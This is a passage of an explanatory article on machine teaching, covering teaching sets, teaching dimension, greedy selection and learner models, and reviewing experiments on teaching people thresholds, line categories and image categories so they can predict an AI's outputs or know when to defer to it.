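# Machine teaching for showing people how an AI behaves

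## The theory of choosing examples, and what there is to teach about an AI

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose examples for a learner when the teacher already knows the conclusion the learner should reach. Machine learning starts from data and looks for a rule that fits them, while machine teaching starts from the rule and looks for data that will lead a particular learner to it. The learner may be a program or a person. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a geologist who can sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. She can't put that knowledge directly into a student's head, so she picks rock samples to show. Understanding how students learn from samples helps her choose better ones.

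The people who build an AI system are in much the same position as the geologist. They can run the system on thousands of cases and record what it does and where it fails. The doctor or driver who has to work with it has no time to go through those records, so researchers have used machine teaching to pick a handful of cases for users to study. A recent example is *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), where a policy is a robot's rule for choosing its actions.

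### Finding a threshold

*Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) introduces the idea with a small problem. A rule colors every number between 0 and 1 white if it is below some threshold and black otherwise. The learner knows the rule has this form and wants to locate the threshold to within 0.01.

Suppose first that the learner sees numbers drawn at random, each with its color. The threshold must lie between the highest white number and the lowest black one. With n random numbers, neighbors are on average 1/(n + 1) apart, so a gap of 0.01 takes on the order of 100 examples. A learner that can choose which numbers to ask about needs far fewer. It asks for the color of 0.5, then of the midpoint of whichever half still contains the threshold, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining interval, so seven answers shrink it to 1/128, a little under 0.01.

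A teacher who knows that the threshold is at 0.62 needs two examples, 0.615 labeled white and 0.625 labeled black. For a precision of 0.001, the random learner would need about 1,000 examples and the questioner about 10, while the teacher would still need two, placed closer together.

This works only because the learner knows that there is a single threshold and can tell 0.615 from 0.625. Zhu also considers a learner with poor perception, who finds two examples harder to absorb the closer together they are. If that difficulty equals some constant c divided by the distance between the examples, the best distance is c. So cases right beside the decision boundary (the point or surface where the label changes) are the best to show only if the learner can tell them apart.

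### Teaching sets and the teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned the count of necessary examples into a formal measure, and Shinohara and Miyano arrived independently at the same framework. Let X be the set of possible cases. A rule h gives each case x a label h(x), either 0 or 1. The hypothesis space H is the set of rules that the learner considers possible. It includes the target rule h\*, which only the teacher knows. A set D of labeled examples (x, y) leaves open those rules in H that agree with every example in it, and these rules form the version space:

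VS(D) = { h in H : h(x) = y for every (x, y) in D }

A consistent learner always holds some rule from the version space, though the teacher cannot say which. D is a teaching set for h\* if it leaves only h\* open, that is, if VS(D) = {h\*}. The teaching dimension of h\* is the size of its smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of the whole space H is the largest such number over all its rules:

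TD(h\*, H) = min { |D| : VS(D) = {h\*} }

TD(H) = max { TD(h, H) : h in H }

If the thresholds and cases lie on the grid 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, the teaching dimension is 2, because the grid points just before and just after the color change rule out every other threshold. On the continuous interval, a finite set of examples can make the range of possible thresholds as small as the teacher likes, but can't narrow it to one.

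Goldman and Kearns's definition requires the examples to work for every consistent learner, to prevent the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code. Without a condition like this, they could number the rules and cases in advance and let case 17 stand for rule 17, whatever the case's label. One example would then always be enough.

Suppose an AI answers questions on 11 topics, including soccer, music and politics. On each topic it is either always right or always wrong, so one answer shows which. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) built a simulated AI of this sort for their experiment in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*. Suppose the user also knows that the AI is either right on all 11 topics or wrong on exactly one, which makes 12 possible rules.

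If the AI fails on soccer, one wrong answer about soccer is a complete teaching set, since no other rule in the space predicts it. If the AI never fails, the teacher has only successes to show, and each success excludes only one rule. After successes on ten topics, the AI could still fail on the eleventh, so the user needs all 11 examples and the teaching dimension is 11.

Goldman and Kearns prove that the teaching dimension is at most the number of rules minus one, because a well-chosen example always excludes at least one wrong rule. The 12 rules here reach that limit. They also show that the result depends heavily on which rules are included. Without "it never fails", the teaching dimension of the remaining 11 rules drops to 1. If the AI might instead fail on any combination of topics, there are 2,048 rules, and each takes 11 examples to teach.

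The learner's default matters as much as the size of the space. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) treats the same structure with a later measure, the recursive teaching dimension. This measure sorts the rules into layers. The first layer holds the rules that take the fewest examples. Those rules are then set aside, and the next layer holds the rules that take the fewest examples among those left. Here the 11 failing AIs form the first layer, with one example each. Only "it never fails" remains, and it needs no examples. No rule needs more than one example, so the recursive teaching dimension is 1.

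This is like a user who reasons that the teacher would have shown a failure if there were one. Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019), in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, describe a closely related model in which the learner ranks the rules beforehand and adopts the highest-ranked one that fits the examples. They do not count this as collusion, because further true examples would never make the learner abandon the right rule. Real users may not take a lack of failures in the examples as a good sign, and those who suspect the teacher of hiding failures have good reason not to.

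### The general problem

Exact identification is too strict a goal for most purposes. A user who predicts an AI correctly on 95 percent of cases has learned something useful, and showing 50 more examples may not be worth the user's afternoon. Zhu and colleagues therefore state the problem of machine teaching as a trade-off:

minimize over D: Risk(L(D)) + η · Cost(D)

L(D) is what the learner believes after seeing the teaching set D. Risk measures how far that belief is from what the teacher wants, for instance as the share of cases the learner would get wrong. Cost may be the number of examples or the effort of absorbing them, and η sets how much cost matters relative to error. The teacher can also fix a budget and minimize the error, or fix a tolerable error and minimize the cost. The teaching dimension is the special case in which the teacher tolerates no error and every example has the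 same cost. Zhu found cases where the best teaching set is empty because the effort outweighs the gain.

L is the learner model, which the teacher needs to state the problem. Many learner models are Bayesian. The learner starts with a probability for each rule (the prior) and multiplies it by the probability of the examples under that rule. Suppose one user finds all 12 rules from the earlier example equally likely. After five successes on five topics, seven rules remain and this user gives "it never fails" a probability of 1/7. A second user starts out 90 percent sure that the AI never fails, and is 94 percent sure after the same five successes. One failure on soccer brings both users to the same conclusion.

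A teacher with the wrong model of the learner chooses the wrong examples. Zhu and colleagues show this with a line through the origin, where the teacher wants to convey a slope of 1. The learner uses ridge regression, which shrinks estimates toward zero, so the teacher compensates by showing a point above the true line. If the teacher assumes a shrinkage setting of 1 but the learner's is 2, the learner infers a slope of 2/3 instead of 1.

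### Greedy selection

Even with a perfect model of the learner, the best teaching set is hard to compute. Goldman and Kearns show that finding it is the same as the set cover problem. Each example excludes some of the wrong rules, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that exclude them all. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every large instance in reasonable time.

Most researchers settle for greedy selection. The teacher starts with an empty set, computes how much each available example would help the modeled learner, adds the best one, and repeats the computation with that example already in the set.

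A greedy teacher, which always picks the example that excludes the most remaining wrong beliefs, can show more examples than necessary. Suppose a user might hold any of six wrong beliefs about an AI. Example A excludes beliefs 1, 2, 3 and 4; example B excludes 1, 2 and 5; and example C excludes 3, 4 and 6. The greedy teacher shows A first, then needs both B and C to exclude 5 and 6, although B and C alone would have excluded all six.

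The loss has a limit, though, because examples of this kind have diminishing returns. B excludes three beliefs if it comes first and only one if it comes after A. This property is called submodularity: adding an example to a teaching set D raises its benefit F(D) at least as much as adding the same example to a larger set that contains D. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) explains why this holds for a learner who simply crosses out beliefs. An example rules out the same beliefs whenever it appears, but earlier examples may already have excluded some of them, so showing it later can never exclude more than showing it earlier.

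When F is submodular and extra examples never hurt, k greedy choices achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the benefit of the best possible k examples. At each step, adding all k of the best examples would close the remaining gap between the greedy set and the best set, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it by itself. The greedy choice closes at least as much. After k choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of its original size, which is never more than 1/e. If users would make 40 errors without teaching and 10 after the best nine examples, they would make at most about 21 after nine greedy examples.

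The guarantee has conditions. In *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014) apply greedy selection to a stand-in for the learner's expected error, chosen because it is submodular, and prove that a good score on the stand-in lowers the error itself. Mozannar and colleagues get the 63 percent only if the user never applies the lesson of an example to a case that calls for the opposite decision. In all these papers the guarantee covers the modeled learner, so it does not set a minimum for what a person will learn if the model is wrong.

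### Three things to teach about an AI

The geologist has an obvious goal, which is to teach students to sort rocks correctly. But a user could learn at least three different things about an AI, and each calls for different examples.

One thing to teach about an AI is what it will output. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict which of two labels an image classifier would choose. The classifier labeled one picture of a barn a flagpole, so the right prediction was "flagpole". Yang and colleagues call the rate at which people's predictions match the classifier's labels fidelity, and they distinguish it from accuracy. Someone who recognizes every barn can still have poor fidelity, particularly if they expect the AI to see what people see (belief projection).

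Another thing to teach is when to defer, which means accepting the AI's answer instead of giving one's own. Mozannar and colleagues define the right choice case by case, with the person deferring if the AI's expected loss is no greater than their own. What to teach therefore depends on the user as well as the AI. If an AI is right on 60 percent of political questions, someone who gets 40 percent right alone should defer to it, but someone who gets 80 percent right should not. The teacher needs to know how often the user errs and on which cases. The natural measure of success is team accuracy, which is how often the assisted person's final decision is correct.

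Huang and colleagues teach a third thing, the objective an agent pursues. Their self-driving car scores each possible route by adding up features such as efficiency and distance from other cars, each multiplied by a weight, and takes the route with the highest total. A passenger who understands how the car trades one feature against another, even without knowing the weights, can predict what it will do in traffic new to both of them. Many situations are useless for teaching this. On an empty highway, for example, a cautious car and an aggressive one drive alike. The difference shows when another car already occupies the lane they are trying to enter, because the cautious car brakes and merges behind it.

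A user can succeed at one of these and still fail at another. A user who has learned that the AI fails on soccer knows to answer soccer questions themselves, but doesn't know which wrong answer the AI would have given. A user who correctly predicts that the AI will answer "flagpole" will catch the mistake only if they also recognize the barn.

### What every learner model assumes

To choose examples for people, a teacher has to represent them with a mathematical model of a learner. Singla and Zhu (2017), in workshop slides also titled *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, listed the need for a good cognitive model among the field's open problems. The models in the later experiments look very different, but each makes assumptions about the same four points.

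The model has to specify which rules people consider. A user who sorts questions by type ("it is bad with dates") will not learn a rule about topics from examples chosen to separate topics. Singla and colleagues tried to address this by first finding out which features and rules some workers might be using, then teaching other workers. Huang and colleagues assume that passengers already know which features affect the car's behavior.

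It also has to specify what people believe beforehand, since the two users above saw the same five successes and ended up at 1/7 and 94 percent. Mozannar and colleagues suggest measuring this prior by testing people, or guessing that they defer when their own chance of error is high.

How people generalize from an example is probably the hardest to determine. The consistent learner drops every rule that contradicts an example and keeps the rest. Real people may doubt a rule without dropping it, or may fail to notice that two routes differ. In the model of Mozannar and colleagues, people apply the lesson of an example to every case that is similar enough. The teacher has to guess how people judge similarity and how similar a case must be for them to apply the lesson.

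Finally, the classical theory assumes that the learner remembers every example. Without that assumption, as in work on learners with limited memory, the teacher may have to choose different examples. An experiment can also be designed so that people have less to remember. Yang and colleagues displayed the examples beside the picture that people had to judge, and Mozannar and colleagues kept users' own written lessons on the screen during the test.

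| Learner model | Rules considered | Prior beliefs | Generalization | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman and Kearns | Any hypothesis space known to the teacher | None beyond the space itself | Contradicted rules drop out | Every example |
| Singla and colleagues | A finite set of rules for sorting images | A probability for each rule | Contradicted rules become less likely, most of all those that were confidently wrong | Every example |
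| Huang and colleagues | Different weights on known driving features | A probability for each set of weights | Weights that imply a clearly different route drop out or become less likely | Every example |
| Mozannar and colleagues | Defer or do not defer, region by region | An existing habit of deferring or not | The lesson covers all cases within some degree of similarity | Every example |

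## Teaching a boundary on a line to people with limited memory

In theory, the best way to teach a threshold is to show one example just below it and another just above. But when Khan, Zhu and Mutlu asked people to teach a threshold in *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), nobody began with the examples next to it. In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (Patil, Zhu and colleagues, 2014), people who learned a threshold from examples close to it did worse on the test than people who learned from random examples.

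### Boundaries with more than one feature

A threshold is the simplest kind of linear classifier. With several features, a linear classifier multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results (usually with a constant), and chooses the label based on whether the total is above or below zero. The decision boundary is where the total is zero, which is a straight line with two features and a flat surface with three.

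*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) works out how many examples it takes to teach linear classifiers to common learning algorithms. Unlike the consistent learner of Goldman and Kearns, most of these algorithms settle on one boundary among those that fit the examples. A support vector machine picks the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. With one example on each side of a threshold, that boundary is the midpoint between them. A teacher can therefore convey a threshold of 0.62 exactly with examples at 0.61 and 0.63, or at 0.42 and 0.82. Two examples are also enough with a hundred features, if they lie directly opposite each other at the same distance from the boundary.

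Teaching the exact weights can take many more examples. Suppose a classifier has two features, no constant, and weights of 3 and 4. Weights of 0.6 and 0.8 give the same boundary, since dividing both weights by 5 never changes whether the total is positive. But the learner tells these two classifiers apart, because it minimizes its errors on the examples plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty pulls the weights toward zero, and each example can resist only a limited amount of that pull. For a support vector machine without a constant, Liu and Zhu show that the number of examples needed to hold the weights w in place is

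λ‖w‖², rounded up to a whole number

where λ is the strength of the penalty and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. With λ = 1, weights of 3 and 4 take 9 + 16 = 25 examples. Weights of 0.6 and 0.8 take one, so a teacher who only cares about the boundary can aim for those instead.

The same difference exists for logistic regression, which outputs a probability as well as a label. The size of the weights determines how quickly the probability changes as cases move away from the boundary. A person can predict the AI's labels from the boundary alone, but also needs the size of the weights to predict how confident it will be.

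### How people teach a boundary

Khan and colleagues asked 31 people at the University of Wisconsin–Madison to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photos of 29 objects, such as food, furniture and animals, along a ruler that ran from a toothbrush to a building. They then wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each photo, which gave each participant their own boundary along the ruler.

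The participants taught the robot by holding up one card at a time and saying whether the object was graspable. They were asked to use as few cards as they felt necessary. The robot followed movement with its gaze but, unknown to them, learned nothing, so it behaved the same way for everyone.

Two cards, one from either side of the boundary, would have been enough in theory, but people used about eight on average. Twenty started with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with some other object. None started in or around the region where their labels changed. Khan and colleagues classed 14 people as starting with a clear case of each kind and then moving inward, 14 as working along the ruler from one end toward the other, and three as showing only graspable objects. The split between the two larger groups is rough because it depends mostly on whether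 the first two cards had different labels. When asked why they had not started near the boundary, most participants said they wanted to begin with clear examples.

Machine learning researchers call the progression from clear cases to ambiguous ones curriculum learning. It can help people too. Khan and colleagues cite an experiment by McCandliss and colleagues in which Japanese speakers became better at telling English "r" from "l" if they heard exaggerated versions of the sounds first.

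Khan and colleagues suggest that participants avoided the most informative examples because they did not think of the task as one-dimensional. A toothbrush and a building differ in many ways, such as size, weight, color and material, and the robot might not know which of these matters. In their model, a learner sees d features, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Only one feature is relevant, and its threshold is at 0.5. The learner considers every rule that puts a threshold on a single feature and picks at random among those that fit the examples so far.

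Suppose a learner sees two examples with different labels, and only one of their ten features is relevant. On each irrelevant feature, the two examples are on average 1/3 apart, and any threshold between them fits. The nine irrelevant features therefore leave an average total width of 3 for wrong rules. If the examples lie right beside the boundary on the relevant feature, they leave almost no width there, so the learner will almost certainly pick a rule about an irrelevant feature and be wrong half the time.

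If the examples lie at 0 and 1 instead, the relevant feature keeps a width of 1 out of a total of 4, so the learner has a one in four chance of using it. A random threshold on that feature is wrong on a quarter of cases on average. The expected error falls from 50 percent to about 44 percent. The pair beside the boundary does worse because it excludes almost all the decent thresholds on the relevant feature along with the bad ones.

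If u is the total width left on the irrelevant features, the best pair lies at a and 1 − a, where

a = (√(u² + 2u) − u + 1) / 2

With no irrelevant features, u is 0 and a is 0.5, so the best examples are right at the boundary. With ten features, u averages 3 and a is 0.94. Further examples shrink u quickly, because their labels rarely line up along an irrelevant feature. If the teacher keeps showing pairs, the formula puts the first at about 0.06 and 0.94, the second at 0.18 and 0.82, the third at 0.30 and 0.70, and the fourth at 0.39 and 0.61. This easy-to-hard order results solely from trying to reduce the learner's error at each step.

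The explanation also predicts that people will start at the boundary if there are no irrelevant features. Zhu (2013), in *Capacity, Learning, Teaching*, reports a second task in which 32 people taught with lines instead of objects. Of these, 56 percent used the boundary strategy and 19 percent started from the extremes. This fits the prediction, since lines have far fewer features than furniture and animals. But it is weaker evidence than a direct test, because lines also differ from the objects in other ways, such as how easy they are to put in order.

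### A learner who retrieves one memory

Khan and colleagues' robot never learned, so their experiment can't show whether people were right to avoid the boundary. Patil and colleagues tested people as learners, asking them to sort horizontal lines into two categories by length, the only relevant feature. If boundary examples are bad only because the learner doesn't know which feature matters, those examples should have worked well in this task. Patil and colleagues expected them to fail because of how people use memory.

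The idea came from *Limits in decision making arise from limits in memory retrieval* (Giguère and Love, 2013), which proposed that people facing an uncertain decision retrieve a small, partly random selection of relevant memories. It found that people did better on a test after idealized training, which plays down ambiguous cases, than after training on cases that matched the test.

A small example shows why retrieval matters. Suppose a line counts as long if its length is above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a learner remembers one short line and one long line. To judge a new line, the learner recalls one of the two at random and answers with its label. The learner is more likely to recall the line that is more similar to the new one, and similarity halves with every 0.1 difference in length.

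The teacher first tries examples at 0.45 and 0.55. The new line, of length 0.7, is 0.15 from the long example and 0.25 from the short one. The long example is twice as similar, so the learner answers correctly two times in three. The learner still makes an error one time in three on longer lines, because their distances from the two examples also differ by only 0.1.

With examples at 0.15 and 0.85, the line at 0.7 is 0.15 from the long example and 0.55 from the short one. The long example is now 16 times as similar to it as the short one, so the learner is right 94 percent of the time. The learner does no worse on any other line, and for lines between 0.45 and 0.55, both pairs of examples give the same accuracy.

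Both pairs of examples are centered on 0.5, so a learner who always compared both memories and went with the closer one would make no errors with either pair. The clearer examples help only because the learner doesn't always retrieve both memories.

### The generalized context model

Patil and colleagues used a fuller version of this learner, the generalized context model, which psychologists developed to describe how people sort things into categories. It assumes that people remember individual examples and judge a new case by its similarity to them. Mozannar and colleagues make a related assumption when they model how people decide whether to rely on an AI. For the lines, the model gives the probability of answering "long" as

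P(long) = (b + S_long)^γ / [(b + S_long)^γ + (b + S_short)^γ]

S_long is the total similarity between the new line and all the long lines in memory, and S_short is the same for the short lines. An example at distance d contributes e^(−cd), so c sets how fast similarity fades with distance. The constant b stands for irrelevant memories that come to mind whatever the new line looks like. The exponent γ determines how reliably the learner chooses the category with more support.

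Patil and colleagues interpret γ as a measure of memory capacity. In a related model, people retrieve memories one at a time until one category is γ steps ahead, and on average their choices match the formula. A low γ means they stop after a few memories. The learner in the small example, who stops after one, has γ = 1 and b = 0.

Patil and colleagues fitted the model to data from one of Giguère and Love's experiments to get realistic parameter values. The best fit was b = 5.07, c = 2.96 and γ = 4.80. For comparison, they created a high-capacity learner with the same b and c but a γ ten times larger.

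The two learners differ greatly when the examples are near the boundary. If both see ten long lines at 0.565 and ten short ones at 0.435, the low-capacity learner calls a new line at 0.7 long 72 percent of the time, and the high-capacity learner does so more than 99.9 percent of the time. If the examples are at 0.87 and 0.13 instead, the low-capacity learner improves to 91 percent.

### Four teaching sets and 600 people

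For each learner, the teacher looked for the 20 examples that would give the lowest expected error on 60 test lines spaced evenly along the scale. A test line's length only made one category more likely, so even a perfect learner would be wrong 21.6 percent of the time. But in the teaching sets, every line above 0.5 had one label and every line below it had the other.

For the low-capacity learner, the best set consisted of two tight groups far from the boundary. For the high-capacity learner, many sets were equally good, because the only requirement was that the innermost examples on each side be the same distance from the boundary. Patil and colleagues picked two of those sets, one with groups close to the boundary and one with examples spread outward from it. They also included random sets, whose labels were as uncertain as those in the test.

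| Teaching set | Position of the examples | Predicted error, low capacity | Predicted error, high capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clump-Far | Groups near 0.13 and 0.87 | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Spread | Evenly spaced outward from the boundary | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Clump-Near | Groups near 0.435 and 0.565 | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random | Anywhere on the scale | 33.2% on average | 26.2% on average |

The two learner models' predictions differ most clearly for Clump-Near, which should work better than random examples if people have high capacity and worse if they have low capacity.

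Patil and colleagues recruited 600 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each to one of the four kinds of set. Participants saw 20 training lines one at a time, pressed a key to choose a category, and learned whether they were correct. They then categorized the 60 test lines without feedback.

People who trained on Clump-Near did significantly worse on the test than people who trained on random lines. Clump-Far and Spread both led to significantly better results than either, with no significant difference between them. In *Machine Teaching and its Applications*, Zhu (2018) reports test accuracies of 72.5 percent with the optimal set and 69.8 percent with random items. The low-capacity model correctly predicted which sets would work better, but it predicted a gap of almost 9 percentage points, much larger than the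 actual 2.7.

Patil and colleagues also counted how often participants put neighboring test lines in opposite categories, which they took as a sign of noisy retrieval. Participants did this less often after Clump-Far and Spread, and those who did it more often tended to make more errors.

Poor perception would have given Zhu's learner the same trouble as the Clump-Near group. At the end, however, every participant saw the lines at 0.435 and 0.565 side by side, and 97 percent correctly picked the longer one. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the group could not see the difference between the lines. But the two lines differed by only 52 pixels, and comparing them side by side is easier than comparing one line with a memory of another that appeared elsewhere on the screen. Some of the difficulty may have been in remembering lengths precisely, which the model does not represent.

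### Objections to the experiment

The NeurIPS conference, which published the study, also posted the reviewers' comments and a reply from Patil and colleagues. One reviewer considered random examples a weak baseline. Another pointed out that the teacher could only choose clean labels, so part of the idealization came from the setup. Patil and colleagues answered that the teacher could put the examples anywhere, and that it moved them away from the boundary without being told to.

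The objection weakens the comparison with random examples. People who trained on random lines sometimes learned that a long line belonged with the short ones, and they agreed with the best possible answer on only 65.2 percent of training trials, against 89.9 percent for Clump-Far. Clean labels alone might explain why the Clump-Far group did better on the test. But the Clump-Near group also had clean labels and still did worse than the Clump-Far group, which shows that distance from the boundary matters.

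A reviewer also asked why the best examples were not at the very ends of the scale. Patil and colleagues replied that the fitted γ determines their position. The background constant b also affects their position, because it makes examples too far from most test lines add too little similarity to stand out from the irrelevant memories. Without b, moving the two groups outward would never hurt the modeled learner.

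The same reviewer doubted that γ measures memory at all. A low γ could also come from a person who remembered every example but answered somewhat carelessly. In newer work on memory retrieval, *Flexible decisions arise from resource-rational memory sampling*, Nicholas, Chen and Mattar (2026) tracked people's eyes while they made decisions in front of a blank screen. People looked toward the places where they had earlier encountered the relevant experiences, and where they looked influenced what they chose. A neural network that learned to weigh the effort of retrieval against its expected benefit reproduced both the choices and the eye movements.

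This supports the idea that people retrieve memories selectively. It also suggests that no single γ describes a person, because someone might search their memory longer when more is at stake. Nicholas and colleagues did not study teaching, so it is still unknown whether higher stakes would make boundary examples more useful.

Each participant saw the training lines in a random order, so the experiment did not test whether people should see clear cases first and boundary cases later, as Khan and colleagues' model implies. Patil and colleagues name this as a topic for future work. The two models give different reasons for starting with clear cases, one involving irrelevant features and the other limited memory, and both may apply to a real learner.

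### From lines to an AI's behavior

An AI's behavior can also have a boundary. Suppose an image classifier works well on bright pictures and fails on dark ones. Users who study a bright picture it got right and a dark one it got wrong have to infer how dark a picture must be before the classifier fails, much like the participants who sorted lines.

In Patil and colleagues' task, the boundary was exactly in the middle of the scale, so there was plenty of room for clear examples on both sides. If an AI fails only in extreme conditions, there is no such room on the failure side. For example, if pictures are scored from 0 (brightest) to 1 (darkest) and the classifier fails above 0.9, every failure is within 0.1 of the boundary. A success at 0.13 and a failure at 0.97 would be easy to tell apart, but a user who judges by similarity would put the boundary at their midpoint, 0.55, and distrust the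 AI on many pictures that it handles well. A success at 0.83 would move the midpoint to the true boundary, but the two examples would be only 0.14 apart, about as close as the Clump-Near groups, from which people learned very little. The teacher could instead show many more successes than failures, and the extra memories might shift the user's boundary, as the generalized context model predicts.

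Participants in the lines task also had only length to consider, whereas users of an AI may not know whether its failures depend on brightness, on the subject of the picture or on something they have never thought of. The task had clean labels too, which an AI's successes and failures may not provide. If the classifier gets 60 percent of fairly dark pictures right, a set that shows only successes on bright pictures and failures on dark ones does not show the user how often it errs in between.

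The model's recommendations have worked less well with richer material. Zhu's 2018 slides include an experiment by Nosofsky and Sanders in which people who learned from examples chosen with the generalized context model reached 69.3 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for random examples and 71.2 percent for examples chosen to cover the categories broadly. Zhu lists the experiment as a case where the optimal set was no better for people and the experts went on to revise the model. He considers this outcome useful too, because when the chosen examples don't help people learn more, researchers find out that their account of learning is wrong.

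Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues (2019), in *Model-guided search for optimal natural-science-category training exemplars*, used the model to look for good examples for teaching types of rock. People classified new rocks better after seeing a wide range of examples of each type than after training intensively on a few. The model had predicted this, although other results differed systematically from its predictions. Rocks of one type can look very different from each other, and two tight groups of examples would leave out most of that variety. The situations in which an AI fails can be just as varied, so a teacher who copied the Clump-Far design might show a user one clear kind of failure and leave them unprepared for the others.

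## Teaching image categories to online workers

Patil and colleagues used lines that differed only in length, so the experimenters knew how far each one was from the boundary. Photographs of butterflies have no such scale, so a teacher choosing among them first has to find out which features people notice and which rules they build from those features.

Scientists and companies pay online workers to label images, and the workers make mistakes. Other researchers had mostly dealt with the mistakes afterward, for example by combining the answers of several workers. Singla and colleagues instead wanted to train the workers first. Their method needs correct labels for only a small collection of images, which they use for teaching. They assume that a worker who learns to sort these images can also sort new ones of the same kind.

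### A learner who can return to a wrong rule

The STRICT algorithm begins with a finite set of candidate rules. Each rule h, usually a linear classifier, gives an image x a score h(x). The sign of h(x) is the label, and the absolute value of h(x) is the rule's confidence. One of the rules, the target h\*, labels every image in the teacher's collection correctly.

The modeled worker follows one rule at a time. She starts with a random rule, chosen with the prior probabilities P₀, and keeps it as long as the correct labels agree with it. When a label contradicts her rule, she draws again from the whole set, and rules with fewer and less confident mistakes are more likely to come up. After a set A of images, the probability that she holds rule h is

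P(h | A) = Q(h | A) / Z(A)

Q(h | A) = P₀(h) · ∏ 1 / (1 + e^(−α·h(x)·y))

Here y is the correct label, +1 or −1, and the product covers only the images in A that h gets wrong. Z(A) is the sum of Q over all the rules, so the probabilities add up to 1.

A rule loses at least half its weight with each mistake, and α determines how much more it loses when the mistake is confident. With α = 2, a rule keeps 45 percent of its weight if its score is 0.1 on the wrong side, and 12 percent if its score is 1 on the wrong side. The worker may still draw either rule, even immediately after it fails. As α grows, the weight of contradicted rules approaches zero, and the model approaches the consistent learner of Goldman and Kearns.

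The best image to show depends on whether the learner is consistent or noisy. Suppose a worker might hold the target rule or one of three wrong rules, each with a starting weight of 1. A borderline photo contradicts all three wrong rules, but each by a score of only 0.1. A clear photo contradicts two of them, each by a score of 1. The borderline photo is better for a consistent learner because it excludes every wrong rule. For the noisy learner with α = 2, the borderline photo leaves the wrong rules with a total weight of 1.35, while the clear photo leaves them with 1.24. If the three rules are wrong equally often, the teacher should show the noisy learner the clear photo.

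### The greedy objective and its guarantee

STRICT scores a teaching set by the amount of error it removes:

F(A) = Σ [P₀(h) − Q(h | A)] · err(h)

The sum covers all the rules, and err(h) is the share of images in the collection on which h disagrees with the target. A rule that is wrong on 40 percent of images therefore counts four times as much as an equally likely rule that is wrong on 10 percent. The score uses Q, the weights before division by Z(A), because this makes it submodular. STRICT builds the teaching set greedily. At each step, it adds the image that raises F the most and lowers the weight of every rule that the image contradicts. It stops when F reaches the learner's initial expected error minus P₀(h\*)·ε, where ε is the error the teacher will tolerate.

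The algorithm stops once the wrong rules' remaining weights, each multiplied by that rule's error, add up to at most P₀(h\*)·ε. Dividing this sum by Z(A) gives the learner's expected error. The target rule never loses weight, so Z(A) is always at least P₀(h\*), and the expected error is therefore at most ε.

Let OPT(e) be the smallest number of images that could bring the modeled learner's expected error down to e. Singla and colleagues prove that STRICT needs at most

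OPT(P₀(h\*)·ε/2) · log(1 / (P₀(h\*)·ε))

images. With 16 equally likely rules and a tolerance of 10 percent, this is about five times the size of the best teaching set for an error of 0.3 percent. The comparison is with a teacher who aims much higher, so STRICT could use more than five times as many images as the best set for 10 percent.

For linear rules, they also give a limit that doesn't depend on the best possible set. Getting the error below ε takes at most 8·log²(2/ε) images, if the collection has at least that many images in every group that all the rules treat alike. With natural logarithms, the limit is about 72 images for an error of 10 percent and about three times as many, 225, for 1 percent.

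### Insects, butterflies and woodpeckers

Singla and colleagues first taught simulated workers. Because a real worker's α is unknown, they deliberately gave STRICT wrong values for it. For learners with an α of 1, 2 or 3, any setting between 1 and 5 worked as well as the true one. STRICT can therefore work despite some learner mismatch (a difference between the learner model and the learner), at least in how strongly contradictions count.

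The algorithm also chose easy images before hard ones, as in the model of Khan and colleagues, although nothing in it requires this order. Clear images come first because they reduce the weight of bad rules the most. Once those rules have little weight, most of the remaining error comes from rules close to the target, which only harder images contradict.

They then taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to answer three yes-or-no questions, each with a different source of features and rules.

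| Task | Images for teaching and testing | Features | Candidate rules | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this insect a Vespula or a Weevil? | 160 and 40 synthetic images | Relative size and color contrast of the head | Straight boundaries in eight directions | 780 |
| Is this a butterfly or a moth? | 160 and 40 photos | Two dimensions inferred from workers' labels | 15 rules inferred from workers, plus the target | 300 |
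| Is this a red-cockaded woodpecker? | 80 and 20 photos | 13 visible attributes, such as a black forehead | 339 rules, all but the target using at most two attributes | 520 |

The insects were imaginary, so no worker could already know them. For the butterflies, 60 other workers labeled the teaching images without any training. A program then arranged the images on a plane and, for each worker, drew the line that best explained their answers. Some workers tended to call certain moths butterflies, and their lines reflected this. For the woodpeckers, Singla and colleagues used attributes that workers had already recorded for each photo. The target rule counted a solid breast pattern, a solid belly pattern and a red crown as evidence against the endangered red-cockaded species.

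Workers guessed the category of each teaching image and then saw the correct label. Afterward they sorted new images without feedback, 16 in the woodpecker task and 10 in each of the others. Some groups received no teaching, while others saw random images or images chosen by SetCover, a teaching algorithm that assumes a consistent learner.

STRICT reduced errors on all three tasks compared with no teaching (p < 0.001 for insects and woodpeckers, p = 0.01 for butterflies), and longer teaching helped more. Singla and colleagues plot the workers' error rates but don't give the figures in the text. The plots show lower error rates for STRICT than for both other teachers on every task, but the statistical support varies. For insects, p = 0.05 against either teacher. For woodpeckers, p = 0.002 against SetCover and 0.07 against random images. The paper reports no p-values for these comparisons on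 butterflies.

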